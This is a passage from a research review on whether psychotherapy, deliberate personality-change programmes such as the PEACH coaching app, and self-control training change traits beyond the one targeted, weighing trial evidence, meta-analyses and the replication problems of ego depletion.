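The large change in neuroticism is weak evidence of spillover, because neuroticism is so close to what therapists treat. Roberts himself told Yates that it was no surprise to see the most change there. One standard questionnaire includes the question "Would you call yourself a nervous person?", and a patient whose panic attacks have stopped may well change her answer. Extraversion is a less obvious target, but therapists often encourage depressed patients to see friends, and treat social anxiety by having patients talk to people.

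Agreeableness and conscientiousness provide a better test, since few patients seek therapy because they are rude or untidy. *Personality Traits and Psychopathology Over the Course of Six Months* (Hengartner, von Wyl and colleagues, 2020) followed 47 outpatients in Zurich through their first six months of therapy. Their agreeableness and conscientiousness hardly changed, while their neuroticism, extraversion and openness changed modestly. A study this small could easily miss a change of 0.1 standard deviations, so it does not contradict the small improvements in the larger review.

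Agreeableness sometimes changes more. *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* reports that depressed patients became less disagreeable over six weeks, whether they received therapy with the hallucinogen psilocybin or took the antidepressant escitalopram. Neither group took only a placebo, so some of the improvement may have come from recovery that would have happened anyway.

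Conscientiousness may also be more closely related to what therapy treats than it seems. Depression makes it hard to concentrate and finish things, so a patient who recovers may start paying his bills on time. That would be a real change in his conduct, but it might disappear if the depression returned.

### Are patients only less depressed when they fill in the form?

A depressed woman might describe herself as nervous, withdrawn and lazy, and three months later, after recovering, as calm, sociable and hard-working. According to the state-artifact position, only her mood has changed, while according to the cause-correction hypothesis, her traits changed before her mood did.

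The best way to decide between them is to measure moods and traits repeatedly and see whether changes in mood account for the changes in traits. Too few of the 207 studies did this, so Roberts and colleagues relied on three indirect arguments, and Roberts says none of them is definitive.

The first argument is that the traits of people in treatment improved more than those of people in control groups, so natural recovery and regression to the mean cannot explain all of the change. But treatment also improves people's moods. Sauer-Zavala, Fournier and colleagues (2020), in *Does the unified protocol really change neuroticism?*, point out that this comparison does less to rule out mood as an explanation if symptoms improved by different amounts in the two groups.

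Roberts also cites studies of people who were not in distress, such as healthy volunteers who did cognitive training. Their traits improved too, although they had no illness to recover from. He thinks these studies also rule out placebo effects, but healthy people can still expect a course to improve them. In the trial of character strengths described earlier, a placebo improved people's trait ratings about as much as the training did. Jarrett (2017) notes in *A little discussed effect of therapy* that these non-clinical studies were few and tended to be short.

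About 50 studies followed people well past the end of treatment, and the improvements lasted for more than a year without fading. A passing good mood would not last that long, but recovery from depression can, and a patient who is still well a year later will probably still describe herself as a healthy person does. Researchers also often treat the waitlist group after the main trial, which leaves nobody to compare the treated patients with. Jarrett reports that Roberts and colleagues left open whether therapy gives people a new personality or restores the one they had before they became ill. To find out, researchers would need measurements of patients' traits from before the illness.

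### An antidepressant, a therapy and a placebo

If a better mood automatically improved trait scores, patients who recovered on a placebo would describe themselves as less neurotic. Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Personality change during depression treatment*. They randomly assigned 240 patients with moderate to severe depression to the antidepressant paroxetine (120 patients), a placebo (60) or cognitive therapy, a form of CBT (60).

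After eight weeks, the placebo group's depression had improved by 1.2 standard deviations. Their neuroticism had fallen by only 0.18 standard deviations and their extraversion had risen by 0.08, and neither change was statistically significant. Patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism, and 3.5 times as much in extraversion, as placebo patients whose depression had improved equally. When placebo patients later took paroxetine, their traits changed much more than they had on the placebo, according to the National Institute of Mental Health's *Effects on Personality May Be Mechanism of Antidepressant Effectiveness*.

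This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the state-artifact position. However, Tang and colleagues selected patients for high depression scores, not high neuroticism, so regression to the mean probably lowered depression scores more than neuroticism scores.

The results for cognitive therapy are less clear. It changed both traits more than the placebo did. After Tang and colleagues adjusted for improvement in depression, its advantage on extraversion remained, but its advantage on neuroticism was no longer significant (*p* = 0.14). Better mood may explain much of the therapy's effect on neuroticism, though with 60 patients per group the trial could have missed a moderate direct effect.

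Roberts cites the same trial as evidence that therapy may produce lasting recovery by changing traits. Among patients who responded to paroxetine, those whose neuroticism fell further were less likely to relapse. But the trial found no such relationship among patients who responded to cognitive therapy (*p* = 0.86), so it supports his suggestion only for the drug.

Other evidence on antidepressants is mixed. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* reports that paroxetine reduced neuroticism more than a placebo, even after adjustment for three measures of psychological symptoms. This helps address the concern that a general depression scale, which also covers problems such as poor sleep, misses the gloomy thoughts that most affect how people describe themselves. But in *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*,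 escitalopram, a similar drug, had no major direct effect on neuroticism in healthy relatives of depressed patients. None of the relatives seemed highly neurotic at the start, so they may have had little room to improve.

### Measuring moods and traits every week

Stumpp and colleagues collected the kind of data that most of the 207 studies lacked, giving 38 patients questionnaires on neuroticism, anxiety and depression before each weekly session of the Unified Protocol, the therapy designed to reduce neuroticism. Over the first seven weeks, anxiety fell by 0.95 standard deviations, depression by 0.75 and neuroticism by 0.23. Adjusting for anxiety and depression removed more than half of the fall in neuroticism, and the rest was not statistically significant. Over all 12 weeks, though, about 64% of the weekly fall in neuroticism remained after the same adjustment and was statistically significant.

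Stumpp and colleagues suggest that the early change is mostly in mood and that the trait changes later. If so, much of the rapid change in the 207 studies may have been in mood. But all 38 patients received the Unified Protocol, so the study had no untreated group to show how much neuroticism would have fallen without treatment.

They also report that falls in neuroticism predicted improvements in anxiety and depression from one session to the next. But this analysis used neuroticism measured at the same session as the improved symptoms, so it doesn't show that the trait changes first. Neuroticism from the week before predicted neither anxiety nor depression. The order of change is still unknown, and the trait and the symptoms may affect each other within days.

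Stieger, Allemand and colleagues (2022), in *Mindful of personality trait change*, followed 79 patients with substance-use problems through a four-week programme and for six months afterwards. The patients' traits changed a lot, mostly during the programme, and the changes lasted. Clinical states such as stress and depression changed along with the traits but did not fully account for the trait changes.

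Adjustments like these tend to remove too little. If random error makes up 20% of the variation in a depression score, adjusting for the score removes only about 80% of mood's influence, and the remaining 20% can look like a change in the trait. Some studies don't adjust for changes in mood at all. *Use of the Temperament and Character Inventory*, a 2025 study of 319 people in Gestalt therapy, found personality changes that did not depend on how anxious or depressed clients were at the start. But their anxiety fell by about 0.85 standard deviations during therapy, which could have changed how they described their personality.

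### When therapists treat only the symptoms

The Boston trial of the Unified Protocol also included patients who received a standard therapy for their main anxiety disorder and patients who waited for treatment. The standard therapy did not target neuroticism, so any fall in neuroticism among patients who received it would be a form of spillover. Sauer-Zavala and colleagues compared neuroticism in all 223 patients after 16 weeks.

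| Comparison | Difference in neuroticism, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unified Protocol and waitlist | −0.43 | −0.80 to −0.07 |
| Unified Protocol and standard therapy | −0.32 | −0.62 to −0.03 |
| Standard therapy and waitlist | −0.10 | −0.46 to 0.26 |

Standard therapy relieved patients' symptoms more than waiting did, but it hardly lowered their neuroticism. This is evidence against the state-artifact position, which predicts that neuroticism scores will fall when symptoms improve. It is also evidence against broad spillover, because neuroticism is the trait most closely related to anxiety.

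The result makes it less likely that the treatments relieved patients' comorbid disorders by lowering neuroticism, an explanation discussed earlier. If they had, the Unified Protocol should have relieved those disorders more than standard therapy did, but the two relieved them about equally.

These conclusions are tentative. Given the confidence interval, standard therapy could have lowered neuroticism by as much as 0.46 standard deviations. The questionnaire had only 12 yes-or-no questions, and patients' answers to them were not very consistent with one another. The trial took place at the centre that developed the Unified Protocol, and the protocol had almost no advantage over usual treatment in the later Spanish trial.

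The two therapies' effects on neuroticism diverged most in the last four sessions. By then, patients in both therapies were deliberately facing things they feared. Patients in standard therapy practised with particular situations, such as public speaking, while those in the Unified Protocol practised tolerating strong emotions of any kind. Sauer-Zavala and colleagues think this broader practice may explain the difference, though they did not test it separately.

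### Patients outside clinical trials

Observational studies give a less favourable picture. Chow, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Therapy experience in naturalistic observational studies is associated with negative changes*, used two long-running studies, of 1,270 and 5,217 people. They matched people who went to therapy with people who did not but had a similar estimated likelihood of going. Those who went became more neurotic and less conscientious than their matches, and their self-esteem fell.

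Selection is a more likely explanation for this than an effect of therapy. Suppose two women have the same traits at the first survey. One then loses her job, which raises her neuroticism by 0.5 standard deviations, and sees a therapist, who lowers it by 0.3. At the next survey she is 0.2 standard deviations more neurotic than the other woman, even though the therapy helped. Matching people on their traits at the first survey cannot correct for what happened afterwards. *Personality Change*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, suggests another reason, which is that some participants were in therapy under court order.

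Still, ordinary patients may change less than patients in randomized trials, because researchers usually train the trial therapists and check their work. In *Anxiety and Emotional Intelligence as Predictors of Coping with Stress*, a 2026 study of 30 patients with personality disorders, trait anxiety did not change during therapy (*d* = −0.025).

Therapists don't always see the changes their clients report. Bucher, in *The Longitudinal Trajectory and Client-Therapist Agreement of Personality Traits*, analysed 3,440 ratings from 128 pairs of clients and therapists. Clients' ratings of their own neuroticism fell, but their therapists' ratings of it did not. Bucher suggests that the clients may have become less distressed rather than less neurotic. But therapists have the same weaknesses as other informants, and they usually see clients only in their office.

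### Which view predicts this best?

The specificity view predicts that therapy will mainly change what patients work on. That fits the results of the 207 studies, in which neuroticism changed most and agreeableness and conscientiousness changed much less. It also fits the Boston trial, in which neuroticism fell clearly only when therapists aimed at it.

If traits share causes, each should change in proportion to how strongly the shared cause affects it. A cause that affects neuroticism strongly and conscientiousness weakly would produce the same order of changes, so we cannot rule this view out from the averages alone. The best evidence for it is that paroxetine, which teaches no skills, made patients describe themselves as both less neurotic and more extraverted. However, a drug may act on causes that therapy does not affect.

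A new understanding of oneself may sometimes spread to other parts of life. A chapter published by W. W. Norton describes a client of the psychologist Albert Bandura who overcame her fear of snakes enough to handle a boa constrictor, then went home and confronted her landlord about a broken toilet. If most patients had experiences like hers, we would expect larger changes in traits other than agreeableness. If the effects also built on themselves, traits should keep improving after therapy, but in the 207 studies they levelled off after three months.

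Almost all of those studies relied on patients' own ratings, so sceptics can argue that therapy only made patients see themselves more favourably. Jarrett replies that a more favourable self-image should have improved ratings of every trait, and not every trait improved. This only partly answers the objection, because feeling better may affect answers about nervousness much more than answers about curiosity. Tang's trial provides stronger evidence against it, because the placebo patients' depression improved a great deal while their trait ratings hardly changed.

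The specificity view best fits the evidence on agreeableness and conscientiousness. The average patient in therapy for anxiety or depression can expect to become calmer and perhaps a little more outgoing, but probably not much kinder or better organized.

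## When people work on one trait, do their other traits move?

Most therapy patients want relief from a disorder, so if they also become kinder or better organized, that is a by-product. But some healthy people sign up for programmes designed to change their personality. Psychologists call this volitional personality change. Each person usually works on one trait, so researchers can see whether the others change too.

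### How a programme works

PEACH, the smartphone app in the coaching study described earlier, is an example. Stieger, Nißen and colleagues (2018) set out the plan for the app in *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change*. Users choose one goal, such as becoming more extraverted, and a chatbot coaches them through it. The chatbot asks them to compare the person they are with the person they want to be, for example by listing the pros and cons of how they behave now.

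Users then make if-then plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions. Someone who wants to be more extraverted might decide, "If I'm waiting for the lift with a colleague, I'll ask about their weekend." Tying an action to a particular moment is meant to help it become a habit. The app also sets small tasks, prompts users to reflect on how they went, and gives feedback on their progress.

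Only part of the programme depends on the trait a user chooses. Whatever their goal, users think about their strengths and their hopes for the future. These shared activities might directly improve a trait the user didn't choose.

### How much the chosen trait changes

Hudson and Fraley (2015), in *Volitional personality trait change*, ran two of the first experiments on deliberate trait change, each lasting 16 weeks. People who began with the goal of increasing a Big Five trait tended to report an increase in that trait and in the everyday behaviour that goes with it. Hudson and Fraley also used random assignment to test two kinds of help. One was ineffective, but training people to make if-then plans helped them change.

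The PEACH trial was much larger. Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, randomly assigned 1,523 people to start the three-month programme immediately or after a month's wait. Those who started immediately reported larger changes than those still waiting. People who wanted to increase a trait reported a gain of 0.52 standard deviations, and people who wanted to reduce one reported a fall of 0.58. In the ratings by friends and relatives mentioned earlier, the gain was 0.35 and the fall was 0.22, but the fall was not statistically significant.

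The study also lost most of its participants, with only 36% filling in the final questionnaire. Olaru and colleagues found that these people had been more conscientious from the start, by 0.15 standard deviations in their own ratings and 0.29 in ratings by people who knew them. People who were making no progress may also have been more likely to quit. If those who stayed gained 0.52 standard deviations and those who left didn't change, the average gain for everyone who enrolled would be 0.19.

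That is close to the average across studies. *A Systematic Review of Volitional Personality Change Research* (Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn, 2024) combined seven studies of such programmes and found that the chosen trait moved 0.22 standard deviations in the desired direction. The confidence interval runs from 0.005 to 0.43, so the true average could be almost nothing or about twice the estimate. Estimates for individual traits range from 0.15 for agreeableness to 0.38 for extraversion, and only those for extraversion and conscientiousness are statistically significant.

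These before-and-after changes include change that would have happened without a programme. Haehner and colleagues estimate that, over three months without any programme, people who strongly want to change do so by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.04 for young people in general. By these estimates, a programme adds only about 0.08 standard deviations to the change that motivated people make without one. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of studies.

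Such small effects make spillover hard to detect. If a third of a 0.22 gain reached another trait, roughly the share that spread from fear of spiders to fear of heights, that trait would rise by about 0.07. Researchers would need about 3,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

### Which parts of the chosen trait change

Olaru and colleagues made the most detailed study of which traits change. They focused on the three most popular goals among people who completed the final questionnaire, and measured three facets of each trait. The figures below are in standard deviations and are based on self-ratings.

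| Goal | Facet | Difference from other participants at the start | Change after three months | Change after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More extraversion | Sociability | −1.11 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| More extraversion | Energy | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| More extraversion | Assertiveness | −0.40 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| More conscientiousness | Productiveness | −1.23 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| More conscientiousness | Organization | −0.97 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
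| More conscientiousness | Responsibility | −1.14 | −0.09 | 0.19 |
| Less neuroticism | Anxiety | 1.20 | −0.57 | −0.89 |
| Less neuroticism | Emotional volatility | 1.20 | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| Less neuroticism | Depression | 0.49 | −0.22 | −0.36 |

The changes in energy, assertiveness and responsibility were too small to distinguish from chance. The three facets of extraversion rose by 0.40 on average after three months, a moderate increase that came mostly from a large rise in sociability. Someone who looked only at extraversion as a whole would have missed this difference between facets.

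Even within a facet, only some answers changed. People working on neuroticism became more optimistic after setbacks and more comfortable with themselves, which lowered their scores on the depression facet, but they did not report feeling sad or depressed less often. People working on conscientiousness changed significantly on only one question about responsibility, which asked about being steady and dependable.

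Regression to the mean might explain the results for extraversion, but it can't explain those for conscientiousness. People who wanted more extraversion were furthest from the other participants on sociability, the facet that rose most. In conscientiousness, responsibility started almost as low as productiveness and should have risen nearly as much, but it did not rise at all during the programme.

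Olaru and colleagues think people may have worked hardest on the facets they cared about. In a separate study they cite, people who could pick only three facets to change preferred sociability to assertiveness and energy, and productiveness to organization and responsibility. The preferred facets also changed more in the PEACH trial. The trial's extraversion group was 63% male and 59% single, so many of them may have been hoping to meet a partner, which takes sociability more than assertiveness. However, people in the separate study also preferred reducing depression to reducing volatility, while in the PEACH trial the depression facet changed less than volatility.

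This explanation fits the view that training is specific, but nobody recorded how much effort each participant put into changing each facet, and Olaru and colleagues did not plan their analysis in advance.

It is also unclear how much wanting a change matters, as opposed to practising it. In the published peer reviews of Haehner and colleagues' *A Systematic Review of Volitional Personality Change Research*, one reviewer pointed to a study in which people changed more on traits they wanted to change for their own reasons than on traits they felt pressured to change. Haehner and colleagues replied that such motivation may not be necessary, citing a 2021 experiment in which Hudson randomly assigned students to work on either conscientiousness or emotional stability. The reviewer answered that a student can value becoming better organized without having chosen that goal, and Haehner and colleagues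 agreed that the experiment was only indirect evidence.

### Changes in traits people did not choose

Olaru and colleagues also looked at each trait among people who were working on a different one. In seven of the nine facets, and in conscientiousness as a whole, some of these people's answers changed in ways that an overall change in the facet or trait could not explain. Olaru and colleagues had expected the answers to stay fairly steady, and they call these changes "side-effects" of the programme.

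The clearest example is that people became more comfortable with themselves whichever goal they had chosen. This is part of low neuroticism, so people working on extraversion or conscientiousness gained a benefit they had not chosen. The programme seems to have done this even though it did not change every part of the traits it targeted. A shy man who finished it might feel better about himself and go out more often, but still not speak up when his landlord overcharges him.

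The evidence for the side-effects has several limits. The test can show that some answers moved differently from others, but not that people improved. It also detects a given change more easily in a larger group, and the groups working on other traits were two to four times as large as those working on the trait in question. There was no untreated group for comparison. If people simply came to see themselves more favourably, as sceptics suspect, we would expect an answer about being comfortable with oneself to be among the first to change. In the placebo-controlled trial of character strengths, people who trained a single strength also reported improvements in other traits, but so did people given a placebo.

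Allemand and colleagues describe two studies of a two-week text-message programme that give better evidence that people mainly change what they work on. The 255 participants across both studies chose to work on either self-discipline, a facet of conscientiousness, or openness to action, a facet of openness that involves trying new things. Self-discipline rose more in the group that chose it, and openness to action rose more in the other group. According to Olaru and colleagues, the changes were still there six weeks later.

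This design has an advantage over a waitlist because a programme that only made people feel better about themselves should have raised both ratings about equally in both groups. But people probably chose the facet on which they felt weakest, so regression to the mean could also produce the difference between the groups. The result is also compatible with a good deal of spillover, because a facet can rise more in one group and still rise in the other.

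Kemmerly and Jayawickreme used a similar design for a moral trait. In their five-week programme, 87 people chose to become more compassionate and 92 to become more conscientious. Both groups made if-then plans and reviewed their progress every three days, and both reported changes in the trait they had chosen. Kemmerly and Jayawickreme warn that, without a randomized control group, they can't rule out expectancy, demand effects or regression to the mean.

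### Training one trait and then another

Researchers can also look for spillover by training two traits in turn and checking whether the second changes before its own training starts. Gabriela Küchler and her colleagues did roughly this in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, using the eight-week, in-person training described earlier. The first four weekly sessions dealt with stress and emotions, and the last four with social skills. If each half changed only the trait it targeted, emotional stability should have risen mainly in the first half and extraversion mainly in the second.

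| | Change in weeks 1–4 | Change in weeks 5–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability (five-point scale) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Extraversion (five-point scale) | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Extraversion rose by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation before the trainers started working on it. It may have risen faster then than afterwards, but the two estimates are too uncertain to be sure. Scores on the implicit association test also rose significantly in the first half of the training, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

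This may be real spillover from emotional stability to extraversion, since calmer people may find it easier to talk to others. But the participants also practiced socializing from the start. They met weekly in groups of five to twelve, chose a training partner at the first session, and had tasks between sessions, including planned social interactions. The trainers also encouraged them to keep doing the emotional exercises in the second half, which could explain why emotional stability kept rising. The two halves of the training therefore overlapped too much to show whether one trait changed the other.

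The analysis also left out the trial's waitlist group, so some of the early rise might have happened without training, as it did for people on the waitlist in the experiments on self-improvement and self-acceptance.

If practice made people more extraverted, those whose weekly behaviour changed most should have gained most in extraversion. Küchler and colleagues found this pattern for emotional stability but not for extraversion, although their estimate for extraversion was imprecise. Wanting to change didn't explain the gains in extraversion well either, since participants over 50 were 0.36 standard deviations less keen than younger ones to become more extraverted but gained about as much.

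The gain in extraversion also faded. The average score was 3.21 before the training, about 3.40 at the end and 3.29 a year later, while emotional stability held steady. Only 100 of the 165 people answered the final questionnaire, so these averages don't all describe the same people. Still, the fall is consistent with the weekly group making people more sociable only while they attended it.

### Practising kindness and becoming less manipulative

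Hudson tested for spillover more directly by measuring the "Dark Triad", three traits that his programme did not target: Machiavellianism (a cynical willingness to manipulate others), narcissism, and psychopathy, which involves impulsiveness and a lack of remorse. According to Neuroscience News' *A Surprising Way to Tamper Ugly Dark Triad Personality Traits*, he gave 467 students tasks to help them change the Big Five traits they wanted to work on, and asked them about all their traits every week for 16 weeks.

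Only the tasks for agreeableness reduced all three dark traits. SMU's *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality traits* lists two of these tasks, donating money you would normally spend on yourself and asking a stranger about themselves. The dark traits fell even among students who had said they wanted more of them, so a wish to report progress towards their own goals can't explain the result. Students may still have wanted to look good to the researchers, or felt that someone who had just given money to charity couldn't be very selfish.

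The spillover here was to traits that are nearly the opposite of agreeableness. An agreeable person is considerate and helpful, while a person high in the dark traits uses others. Hudson found that the dark traits fell by more than the changes in agreeableness could account for. The tasks may have acted on the dark traits directly, since giving money away is practice at being less selfish as well as at being kind. Or the agreeableness questionnaire may have missed part of the change in agreeableness. Either way, the result is weak evidence that becoming more agreeable would change a more distant trait, such as tidiness.

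### Do the benefits reach the rest of life?

Haehner and colleagues also cite two analyses in which PEACH users' traits changed and their life satisfaction, self-esteem and satisfaction with particular parts of life rose too. They call these gains positive spillover effects. In their first draft, they went further and presented personality change as a way to improve public health.

The reviewers were not convinced. One pointed out that the studies had measured satisfaction and self-esteem, which are worthwhile but not health. Michael Grosz, who signed his review, argued that personality traits predict health but that there is no solid evidence that they cause it, since genes or income could affect both. He added that a programme that improved people's health might do so by changing something other than their personality. Haehner and colleagues put less emphasis on health in the revised paper,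 called the evidence for wider benefits "initial", and asked for more direct tests.

Even the gains in satisfaction may not come from the programmes, since *What Explains Personality Change Intervention Effects?* found that well-being rose about as much among people on the waitlist as among those in the programme. If PEACH does make people more satisfied, it may be because they become more extraverted and make friends, or because they think about their strengths every week.

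Haehner and colleagues note that people's goals and programmes sometimes came with changes they didn't want. One of their reviewers pointed to cases in which conscientiousness fell after people tried to increase it. Perhaps people who try to be organized start to notice how often they fail, which would lower their self-ratings even though their behaviour hadn't got worse.

The most recent review is *Volitional Personality Development* (Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include people who ran the PEACH trial and people who found that waitlist groups improve just as much. They think well-designed programmes may benefit individuals and society, but they want randomized trials with active controls, informant ratings, behavioural measures and long follow-ups. They also warn that programmes could do harm or pressure people to conform.

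Asselmann and colleagues suggest that programmes should target skills and flexible behaviour as well as trait levels. The facet results support this. A general extraversion programme may not help a man who wants to stand up to his boss, and he would probably do better to practise disagreeing with people.

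## Does practising self-control in one activity strengthen it in others?

People in personality programmes work on something they care about, and the coaching may affect several traits at once. Exercises in self-control mostly avoid this problem. For example, a right-handed student might brush her teeth and stir her tea with her left hand for two weeks, then take a test of how she reacts to an insult. The exercise has no obvious connection with anger, so any improvement in her temper would be good evidence of spillover.

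### One strength for every act of self-control

Self-control is the ability to override an impulse or a habit. Roy Baumeister, Kathleen Vohs and Dianne Tice compared it to a muscle in *The Strength Model of Self-Control* (2007). In their theory, refusing a cake, holding back an insult and concentrating on a dull task all draw on the same limited capacity. Using this capacity reduces it for a while, so someone who has just refused a cake should give up sooner on a hard puzzle. Psychologists call this temporary reduction ego depletion. The theory also includes the training hypothesis, that regular practice strengthens the capacity.

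If they are right, the capacity is a common factor that people can raise by practice, and raising it should improve every kind of self-control. Thorndike would have expected much less improvement, because stirring tea and staying calm have few elements in common. In *Does self-control training improve self-control?*, Friese, Frankenbach and colleagues (2017) call the training hypothesis risky because working-memory training rarely improves anything except similar tasks. They also explain that it would be useful if true, because someone who has failed at many diets could build up self-control through an activity that doesn't remind them of those failures.

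Participants usually practise by using their non-dominant hand, avoiding slang, sitting up straight, squeezing a handgrip or doing computer tasks that require them to hold back a response. Most of these exercises last two weeks. The researchers don't teach any technique for resisting temptation, so participants have no obvious skill to reuse elsewhere.

### An insult and a blast of noise

Denson, Capper and colleagues (2011), in *Self-control training decreases aggression in response to provocation in aggressive individuals*, randomly assigned students to two weeks of using their non-dominant hand or to a control group. They told the students that the study was about techniques for people recovering from a stroke. Afterwards, each student gave a two-minute speech over a video link to another student, who was really a recorded actor. The reply was that the speech was boring and a waste of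 time. The student then won a rigged reaction-time game against the same person and could punish them with a blast of noise, choosing its volume and length.

On average, the trained students' blasts were not significantly milder (*p* = 0.18). But in the control group, students with more physically aggressive personalities chose harsher blasts (*r* = 0.39), and in the trained group they did not (*r* = −0.12). Denson and colleagues had predicted that training would mainly help aggressive people, so they took this as support. The evidence is weak, because this difference between the groups was barely significant (*p* = 0.04) and the analysis included only 70 students.

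The trained students also reported feeling less angry about the insult than the control group did, by 0.67 standard deviations. However, the control group had done almost nothing for two weeks except answer two text messages containing simple sums. The trained students had kept diaries and made an effort every day, which may have made them feel more committed to the study or more inclined to report good behaviour.

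### How the estimate shrank

In the first meta-analysis, published in 2010, Martin Hagger and his colleagues found that self-control training appeared very effective. Michael Inzlicht and Elliot Berkman reached much lower estimates in 2015. Friese and colleagues then combined more than three times as many studies as either earlier analysis.

| Analysis | Number of studies | Average effect, in standard deviations |
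|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2010 | 9 | 1.07 |
| Inzlicht and Berkman, 2015, using each study's first outcome | 10 | 0.17 |
| Inzlicht and Berkman, 2015, using each study's last outcome | 10 | 0.62 |
| Friese and colleagues, 2017 | 33 | 0.30 |
| Friese and colleagues, corrected for publication bias | 33 | 0.13 to 0.24 |

Three of the nine studies in the 2010 analysis had extremely large effects, one of them above 8. An effect that large would mean that the average trained person had more self-control than practically everyone in the control group. Inzlicht and Berkman left these three studies out. They also used a statistical method meant to correct for publication bias, which can include only one outcome from each study. Their two estimates, 0.17 and 0.62, come from the same ten studies and differ only because they counted different outcomes.

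Friese and colleagues used every outcome and included ten unpublished studies. They accepted only randomized trials that tested people on something different from what they had practised. Nearly all the tests took place at least a day after the practice ended. An effect of 0.30 puts the average trained person ahead of about 62% of the control group. The lowest corrected estimate, 0.13, would put that person ahead of about 55%.

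There are good reasons to prefer the corrected estimates. The studies averaged only 79 participants, so they have the same problem as the small belonging trials. With two groups of 40, a difference after training must be at least about 0.44 standard deviations to be significant, which is more than twice a true effect of 0.2. Published studies also had larger effects (0.37) than unpublished ones (0.13), though this difference was not quite significant.

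Effects were also larger in studies with inactive control groups (0.43) than in those with active ones (0.23), as in research on brain training. Studies by Baumeister or his known collaborators had an average effect of 0.51, compared with 0.22 for studies by other researchers. Friese and colleagues don't know why. Supporters of the theory may design better exercises or may be biased towards it, or others may be biased against it.

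One result does fit the comparison with a muscle, where extra strength should matter most when the muscle is tired. Training had an effect of 0.60 when people had just done something demanding, but 0.21 when they were fresh. However, the estimates for tired people tended to be less precise, and publication bias inflates imprecise estimates most. Training also had no apparent effect on physical persistence (−0.06), such as how long people can keep squeezing a handgrip, which is one of the standard tests of self-control.

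The benefits may not last either. The average effect was 0.31 shortly after training and 0.18 at later follow-ups, half of which took place within ten days. That drop could be due to chance, but few studies followed people for long enough to find out.

### Longer trials and better control groups

Miles, Sheeran and colleagues (2016), in *Does Self-Control Improve With Practice?*, ran a six-week trial with 174 students. They told the students it was about "brain training". One group used their non-dominant hand, and another did computer tasks that required them to hold back responses. An active control group did difficult maths and language problems, and a fourth group only filled in a weekly questionnaire. Students with daily tasks completed more than 28 of the 30 sessions on average.

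Miles and colleagues then measured self-control in many ways, and training did not improve any of the measures. They recorded how much chocolate students ate during a supposed consumer survey, and whether students were less willing to take advice from Asian people than from white people. They asked about 27 everyday behaviours, including studying, gossiping and drinking. The students also kept a week-long diary of things such as snacks, spending and time watching television.

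Students who had used their non-dominant hand nevertheless believed, more than students in the other three groups did, that their self-control had improved. If Miles and colleagues had relied on these self-reports, they would have concluded that the training worked. This is direct evidence for the sceptics' view that people can describe themselves differently without behaving differently.

The trial is strong evidence against large effects but not against small ones. With groups of this size, it had about a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 on any one measure, and about a 26% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. When Miles and colleagues analysed performance after demanding tasks, they found much stronger support for no effect than for an effect of 1.07, but they could not distinguish no effect from an effect of 0.17.

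Later trials have mostly been discouraging too. Lee and Kemmelmeier (2017), in *How reliable are the effects of self-control training?*, compared two weeks of using the non-dominant hand with keeping a journal of temptations. They tested handgrip endurance in both hands, because the extra use might strengthen one hand without improving self-control. Training did not improve handgrip endurance or students' ratings of their own self-control. But only 113 of the 147 students who started came back after the training, and only 87 came to the final session.

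Kip, Da Silva and colleagues (2021), in *A self-control training app to increase self-control and reduce aggression*, gave students the same kind of exercises by app or by email for ten days. Only the app users rated their self-control more highly afterwards. Neither group changed meaningfully in aggression or on a computer test of holding back responses. The app sent reminders, so its users may have practised more. But they may also have rated themselves more highly because the app encouraged them.

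The most telling evidence that self-control training doesn't reduce aggression comes from researchers who had expected it to work. In ISRA's *Is Practicing Self-Control the Key to Reducing Aggression?*, Joanne Beames and Thomas Denson, who had led the noise-blast study, wrote that the method appeared effective, and their own meta-analysis had found an average effect of 0.36. They announced a trial in which people would practise self-control for 4 or 12 weeks while an active control group monitored similar behaviour. *Twelve weeks of self-control training does not reduce aggression* (2023) reports that neither length of training reduced aggression compared with the control group. The earlier study had looked promising because training seemed to help particular kinds of people, but the researchers found no sign of this in the new trial.

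Children don't seem to benefit more than adults. *Cognitive control training with domain-general response inhibition does not change children's brains*, by Ganesan, Thompson and colleagues, reports a preregistered randomized trial in which children practised holding back responses for eight weeks. The training changed neither their brains nor their behaviour.

Some researchers still think practice works. De Ridder, van der Weiden and colleagues (2020), in *Just do it*, used an electronic diary to follow a varied group of adults, not just students, for four months, which is much longer than most trials. They concluded that exercising self-control every day improves it. But people who practise regularly may simply be more motivated than those who don't.

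### Does self-control run out?

The strength model's other claim, that using self-control on one task worsens performance on the next, has also done badly in large tests. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) reports an effect of only 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, in experiments with 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. The effect was 0.08, and significant, when the researchers included people they had planned to exclude. An earlier test in 23 laboratories had found no overall effect.

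Baumeister and Vohs (2016) accepted that the theory needed updating but argued that a revised version explains the evidence better than any alternative. In *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), Baumeister and his co-authors write that people conserve their energy before it runs out. They consider ego depletion well established and favour experiments with longer, harder tasks that are sure to tire people.

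This is a reasonable objection to experiments that use a few minutes of mild effort. But Miles and colleagues had students do four demanding tasks in a row, a procedure that Vohs and Baumeister had helped to develop. The students then squeezed a handgrip for 57 seconds, compared with 48 before. They may have been trying harder, or may have got better at the handgrip.

Even if self-control gets tired, it may not get stronger with exercise, just as a phone battery runs down with use but doesn't gain capacity. The revised theory also suggests that if people hold back effort to save energy, training might work by making them more willing to make an effort. Friese and colleagues describe one study that fits this idea. Training made university students less inclined to avoid academic effort, which partly explained an improvement in their grades. That would be a change in motivation rather than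 in strength, and it might not extend to resisting cigarettes.

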